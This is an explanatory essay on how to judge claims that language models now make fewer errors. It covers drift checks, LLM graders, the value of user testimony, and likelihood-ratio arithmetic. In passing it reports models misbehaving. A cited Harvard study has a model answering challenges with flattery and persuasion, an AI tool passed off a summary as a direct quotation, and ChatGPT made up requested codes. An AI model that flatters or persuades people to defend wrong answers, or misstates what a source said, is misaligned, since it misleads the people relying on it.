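She also needs to know that the "old version" is still the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a check that uses the probabilities a model assigns to the possible first words of its reply. The researchers requested these every hour for over four months from 189 services that offered models through a programming interface. They found at least 37 likely changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 services. Providers had disclosed few or none of these changes. The check costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. It can detect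 a change but can't show whether the answers have improved, and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities.

A user who reuses saved prompts has to recheck any answers that can go out of date, since the correct answer to "Who runs this company?" may change between two tests. Some of her prompts may also enter a model's training data, especially if she published them or corrected the model in a chat that the company later used for training. The new model could then do better on her test than on new questions. She can reduce this risk by keeping the correct answers out of her chats and adding new prompts regularly.

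### Who grades the answers

If verifying one answer takes ten minutes, preparing 218 prompts takes about 36 hours. The person who does it has to know the subject, or the saved answers will contain errors. A team can divide the work and reuse most of the answers for the next release.

Once a user has correct answers, a program can do much of the grading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models graded exam answers. With a marking scheme, small models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the scheme, scores rose and the graders disagreed more. The official answer was by far the most useful part of the scheme, so a user has good reason to save verified answers rather than ask a second chatbot whether the first one was right.

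A program that only checks whether a model's output runs is a poor test of its error rate, because it can miss most errors. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, models wrote outputs in formal languages for logic, constraint and planning problems, and 82% of the 1,495 wrong outputs ran without an error message.

Even a decent grader can hide much of an improvement. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the true error rate fell from 10% to 5%, that grader would report a fall from 16% to 13%. She can correct for this if she knows how often the grader makes each mistake:

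true error rate = (reported rate − share of correct answers rejected) ÷ (1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected)

For the old model, this gives (16% − 10%) ÷ 0.6 = 10%, and for the new one, (13% − 10%) ÷ 0.6 = 5%. To estimate how often the grader is wrong, she has to grade a sample herself, and a small sample leaves the corrected rates uncertain.

The correction also fails if the grader treats the two models differently and the analyst uses one set of figures for both. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether an instruction to write plainly improves a model's answers. The grader gives long answers higher scores and the instruction makes answers shorter, so the student at first finds no measurable effect. The grader's scores agree closely with human ones overall, so it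 looks trustworthy. The improvement appears only after a correction based on human-graded answers. A new model that writes shorter answers could cause the same problem, so the analyst should grade some answers from each version herself, without knowing which version wrote them.

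## How much weight practitioner testimony deserves

Few users run tests like these. Most just say what they have noticed. Such practitioner testimony, meaning what experienced users say about a model's reliability based on their own use, varies a lot in value, partly because users who seem to agree are often claiming different things.

### What practitioners have said

After two weeks of early access to GPT-5, Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-5* (2025) that he had "not spotted a single hallucination yet". He hadn't spotted any lately with o3 or Claude 4 either, so he was reporting that hallucinations had become rare in that year's models, not that GPT-5 made fewer than o3. The economist Tyler Cowen, who also had early access, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025) that GPT-5 did much better than o3 on his topics of interest and was "very accurate" on the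 cuisine of northern Ghana.

Others think the problem is as bad as ever or getting worse. In *Hallucination risk is changing. Quickly*, Bailey Klinger (2026) describes two and a half years of running MAIA, an AI business coach that small firms and farmers in Latin America use on WhatsApp. He writes that models became much more accurate between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but that since late 2025 they have made their errors "with more conviction and less hedging". In *LLM Hallucinations Are Still Absolutely Nuts*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes a graduate student who asked Google's Gemini about a psychiatric hospital where deBoer had once been a patient. Gemini gave detailed descriptions of a building and a social club there that deBoer says do not exist. He concludes that "this technology does not work".

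Some users claim only that one kind of error has gone. A commenter in Crooked Timber's *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025) had yet to see his research tool invent a reference, but complained that it cited real references for statements they couldn't possibly support. Willison and Klinger claim more broadly that models came to state fewer false facts about the world. Willison doesn't extend this to other mistakes, which he says models make "all the time". DeBoer's example proves that elaborate fabrications still happen, but one conversation can't show how often.

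None of these people says how much errors fell. Users who give numbers usually estimate an error rate rather than a change in it, and their estimates vary widely. In TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT*, from March 2025, Lance Ulanoff mentions a friend who used AI on insurance documents and expected one fact in ten to be wrong. When Ulanoff polled his followers, 25% of those on Threads thought AI hallucinated 25% of the time, and 40% of those on X thought it did so 30% of the time. Figures for the size of a fall, such as OpenAI's 52.5%, nearly always come from somebody who ran a test.

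### What users see that tests miss

Users are worth listening to mainly because they bring models problems that no test designer would think of. MAIA's users ask how to register with SUNAT, the Peruvian tax authority, or about a fertiliser subsidy for coffee farmers in one part of Colombia. In 2023, general-purpose models often answered such questions with made-up details and advice better suited to Silicon Valley. When Klinger's team tried newer models, its internal tests showed worse coaching until the team adapted the surrounding software, even though published hallucination rates were improving. Claude's users also noticed faults in 2025 and 2026 that Anthropic's evaluations had missed.

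Users also see the harm an error does, which an error rate doesn't measure. A farmer is more likely to act on a wrong answer if the model sounds certain. So Klinger could be right that newer models' errors are more dangerous even if there are fewer.

Some of his supporting evidence is weaker than his experience. He cites a benchmark on which a leading model hallucinated more than 80% of the time. This is probably the AA-Omniscience figure for GPT-5.5, which arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives as 86%. That figure is a percentage only of the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The trend may also have reversed since he wrote in May. By November, Google's Gemini 4 models were declining most of the benchmark questions they couldn't answer.

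The case against testimony is also strong, and Willison's post illustrates it. He is an unusually careful user, and he saw no hallucinations from either o3 or GPT-5. But on OpenAI's prompts, the share of responses with a major error fell by 78% between o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model. After readers objected to his remark, Willison explained that he instinctively avoids prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, such as asking a model without web search for paper citations. He had become so good at avoiding these errors that he could hardly tell from his own use whether they had become rarer.

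A user can also misjudge what counts as an error. DeBoer had last seen the hospital 20 years earlier, and he admits he may be confusing it with another hospital on one point. Some of the details he found implausible could be true, although he is sure the model invented the building.

### When experience trains judgement

Long practice does train judgement in some jobs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which ones in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The situation must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with a particular outcome. People must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick,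 clear feedback.

Nurses in one study of neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. They could learn to do this because infected babies show early signs, and nurses soon find out whether they were right. Someone who picks individual shares gets plenty of practice but has hardly any valid cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein don't accept confidence as a substitute for valid cues or for the chance to learn them, because people can feel just as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one.

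A programmer who runs a model's code comes close to meeting both conditions. A call to a function the model invented produces an error message within seconds, and after a few hundred such errors she knows which requests tend to cause them. Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had passed a threshold two months earlier, after which many harder programming problems became solvable. His report deserves a lot of weight because it describes a large change in work where failures show up quickly, but it deserves less as evidence about code that runs and gives a wrong total.

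Someone who reads history summaries for pleasure meets neither condition. The model's tone is not a valid cue. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao complaining that AI usually gives no good indication of its confidence in an answer. Arguing with the model may not help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which the model responded with flattery and other persuasion when consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong.

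Checking a model's claims about history can take a lot of work. Cowen once wrote that Berthold Lasker had developed a form of chess with randomly placed pieces in the 1880s, and he linked to a text by o3. David Barry (pappubahry) checked o3's sources, found that none supported the claim, and called it a hallucination. Cowen replied that the third volume of a printed biography confirmed it. Barry got the book, found the passage and withdrew the charge, as he recounts in *Partial retraction of 'Misinformation on Marginal Revolution'*. He still considers o3's text full of errors and invented references. Few people would do this much work to check one sentence, and readers who never do can't learn which sentences to distrust.

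Even the programmer gets feedback only on individual answers. If she tells a colleague that errors have halved, nobody comes back a month later to tell her that they actually fell by 20%. So a user may be very good at spotting a bad answer but no better than a beginner at estimating how the rate of bad answers has changed. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise. In their example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

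New models also keep changing the cues. Kahneman and Klein mention an earlier review of professions, which found that experts did better when the things they judged stayed the same, and that livestock judges, for instance, had real expertise. A user has a few months to learn how a model behaves before the company replaces it.

Experience can sometimes mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he checked them by feeling each patient's tongue, and he spread the disease by not washing his hands in between. Similarly, a user who trusts a model may stop checking its output, find no errors because she isn't looking for them, and take this as evidence that her trust was justified.

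### What a small record is worth

A user can have useful evidence without checking hundreds of answers, because a test with low statistical power can still produce a result that should change her opinion.

Suppose the analyst knows that the old model made errors in 10% of its responses. She checks 100 of the new model's answers and finds five errors. By the usual standard this proves nothing, because an unchanged model would make five or fewer errors 5.8% of the time, and she would need about 240 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving. But she can still ask how much more probable her result is if the rate has halved than if it hasn't, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

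- Chance of exactly five errors in 100 at a rate of 5%: 18.0%
- Chance of exactly five errors in 100 at a rate of 10%: 3.4%
- Likelihood ratio: 18.0 ÷ 3.4 = 5.3

To update her opinion, she multiplies the odds she gave beforehand by this ratio. If she thought a halving and no change equally likely, her odds are now 5.3 to 1, or about 84%. A sceptical colleague who gave the halving only a 20% chance should now give it 57%. Other results from 100 checked answers would move her even odds as follows:

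| Errors found | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rate has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 24 | 96% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 11% |

So she can learn quite a lot from a hundred checked answers, or almost nothing if she happens to find seven errors. But this depends on the old rate being right. If all she knows about the old model is that it made ten errors in a hundred answers, finding five with the new one favours a halved error rate by only about 2.5 to 1.

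Most testimony comes without such a record. Suppose that 70% of users would say "it makes fewer errors now" if the error rate had really halved, and that 50% would say so even if nothing had changed, because they had read the announcement or expect new models to be better. (These percentages are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.) One such report then has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4, which raises a 50% probability to 58%. Five independent favourable reports of this kind would be about as strong as evidence as the analyst's five errors in a hundred.

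The listener also has to count the users who don't report an improvement. Each of their responses has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, which lowers the odds more than one favourable report raises them. If seven out of ten independent users say errors have fallen, the combined ratio is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3.

The likelihood ratio would be much higher for a claim that users can judge well. If 90% of users would say that a model no longer invents references when it has nearly stopped doing so, and 15% would say this even when it hasn't, one report would have a ratio of 6. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why it is useful to ask exactly what a user noticed.

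### Why a thousand reports can count as ten

Users read the same news and share the same expectations, so their reports tend to be wrong together. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they reported independently. If 1,000 users did report independently on a new model, and 700 said that it made fewer errors, a listener could be practically certain that the error rate had fallen, even if each report changed the odds by a factor of only 1.4.

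The correction for clustered errors also applies to users' reports. If we assume that reports have a correlation of 0.1 after accounting for the model's actual quality, 1,000 of them carry as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) independent reports, or about 10. The first hundred are equivalent to about nine independent reports, so the other 900 add less than one in total. If 700 of the 1,000 are favourable, that is roughly equivalent to seven out of ten independent reports, which would raise the probability of an improvement from 50% to about 69%. With a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 reports would be equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

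The coverage of GPT-5's launch shows how reports become correlated. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* welcomed the fall in hallucinations based on OpenAI's figures, before its author had tested the model in depth. Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive* quoted Willison and added that he largely backed OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 hallucinated less than its predecessor, although he had noticed no hallucinations from o3 either. This coverage rested on one set of measurements and one person's two weeks of use, but a reader might count OpenAI, two newsletters and an independent expert as four sources in agreement. Kahneman and Klein warn that redundant and flimsy evidence tends to make people too confident.

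Bad news spreads in the same way. In *Spreading misinformation by trusting ChatGPT*, Mann (2025) passed on Barry's charge against Cowen from somebody else's post before Barry withdrew it. Court cases have an even wider effect. According to Fortune (2026), legal decisions that mention AI fabrications rose from two or three a month to about five a day in a year. That number would also rise if more people used AI to write court filings or if judges looked harder for fabrications, but a lawyer who follows such news could easily conclude that models are getting worse.

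The users who post about a model are also not a random sample. Suppose users who notice fewer errors are three times as likely to post about it as those who don't. In the illustrative example, 75% of posts would then be favourable if nothing had changed, and 87.5% if the error rate had really halved. A favourable post is therefore only 1.17 times as likely after a real halving as after no change, while an unfavourable post is half as likely. When enthusiasts post more often, a complaint is thus more informative than praise.

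Other places attract only complaints. The AI Downside's *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026) collects replies to a Hacker News question about simple things that models still get wrong. One person reported bad mistakes on about one bird photo in ten, including one where ChatGPT named the wrong species and described tail feathers that weren't visible. Replies like this can show what still goes wrong, but they can't show a trend, because a forum that size would produce plenty of examples at almost any error rate.

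Some speakers also have something to gain. OpenAI sells the model it measures, and it gave Willison and Cowen access before the public. Klinger's product puts extra checks between the model and the user, so he benefits if readers believe that models can't be trusted without them. This doesn't make any of them wrong, but a statement that a seller would make whether or not it was true isn't evidence for the claim. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Klinger's admission that new models made his own product worse at first is more believable than his explanation of why products need checks like his.

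### "It no longer invents references"

Users are well placed to notice that models fabricate fewer references, because they can usually check whether a reference exists with one click, and the fall since 2023 has been very large for the best models. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, gives a plausible cause: early versions of ChatGPT cited papers from memory, whereas most modern systems search the web first.

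The listener still needs to know how many references the user opened. In April 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania checked more than 200,000 links that AI models and research tools had given as citations. *Citation theatre* reports that they found between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. A user who opened 30 links from a tool with a 3% rate would have a 40% chance of finding no invented ones. At 13%, the chance would be under 2%.

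Measuring citation errors also means checking whether each reference supports the claim, not only whether it exists. Tay distinguishes invented references from real ones that don't support the claim, and the commenter on Crooked Timber complained about the second kind. A user who only clicks the link to see whether the source exists will miss these, and they could even become more common as invented references become rarer.

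When users and testers disagree about how often models invent references, they have often looked at different products. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that invented references persisted in spring 2025 even with web search, in a test that included GPT-4o. The Stanford researchers who found them rare in 2026 used much newer models. So it makes sense to believe a user about her own tool once she has opened a few dozen of its references, and to rely on tests for tools she hasn't tried. A single confirmed fake is enough to refute her claim that a tool no longer invents references, but not a claim that it hardly ever does.

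### "Errors have halved"

Testimony can support the first part of this claim, that errors have fallen, but it provides very little evidence of how much. Even the analyst's record can't settle the amount, because five errors in 100 checked answers are only about 1.7 times as probable if the rate fell from 10% to 5% as they are if it fell to 7.5%. Someone who says errors "halved" but kept no record probably means that they fell noticeably.

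A measurement has to include the old and new error rates, the unit in which errors are counted, and the prompts used. A user can measure the change in her own work by running the old and new models on the same set of her own requests. Measuring it for other people's work requires a published test that includes the base rates OpenAI left out in 2026.

Suppose a company finds that its model's error rate has halved, but an experienced user says she sees no difference. Both can easily be right. If the rate fell from 2% to 1%, she would need to check thousands of answers to see the change, and her requests may have become harder or her standards higher in the meantime. Her report is therefore very weak evidence against the measurement. It would count for more if she had kept records, or if the company hadn't tested the kind of requests she makes.

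If a user says the model's error rate has halved but a good test on similar requests shows no change, the test should carry more weight than her impression. She may still have noticed a real improvement in another part of the product, such as web search.

### "It is reliable enough to stop checking"

This claim depends on how much time an error wastes as well as how often errors occur. Suppose the analyst takes ten minutes to check an answer, and would spend 20 hours on repairs and apologies if a wrong figure reached a client's report. If her checks catch every error, checking saves time overall whenever the error rate is above 10 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.8%. By the rule of three, she would need about 360 checked answers in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below that. If the worst outcome were a bad dinner that wasted half an hour, she could stop checking at any rate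 below a third.

Users know these costs better than any test designer, so their testimony about them is valuable. They are much less reliable on whether the error rate is low enough, because serious errors are rare and a user who has stopped checking hears about few of them. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about bank loans. Few borrowers default, which makes defaults hard to predict by intuition, and banks have largely replaced their loan officers' judgement with formulas.

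A user quoted in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus had been giving ChatGPT transcripts of hours-long livestreams when he noticed that a summary was completely fabricated. He then hid three 12-character codes in the next transcript and asked for them before anything else. ChatGPT gave him invented codes six times. The test took a few minutes, and he could have learned the same thing by running it on the first day.

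Professionals also sometimes trust AI output without checking it. In May 2026, the New York Times corrected an article that misquoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. According to an editors' note reproduced by Willison, an AI tool had presented its summary of his views as a quotation, and the reporter hadn't checked it.

Users should not stop checking a model's answers until its rate of serious errors has been measured on the same kind of task, using a random sample that includes answers that looked fine. A programmer who says she has stopped checking usually still checks by running the code. Her advice is sound for people who also run the code, but dangerous for someone reading a model's answers about history, who has no comparable test.

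A user who says it is safe to stop checking should continue if the measured error rate is too high given the harm an error could do. If the rate is low enough but a user has caught a serious error, she should keep checking answers to that kind of request until somebody has tested it separately. Caution makes sense in both cases because a few unnecessary checks take minutes, while a user who stops too early may not find out that she did for months.
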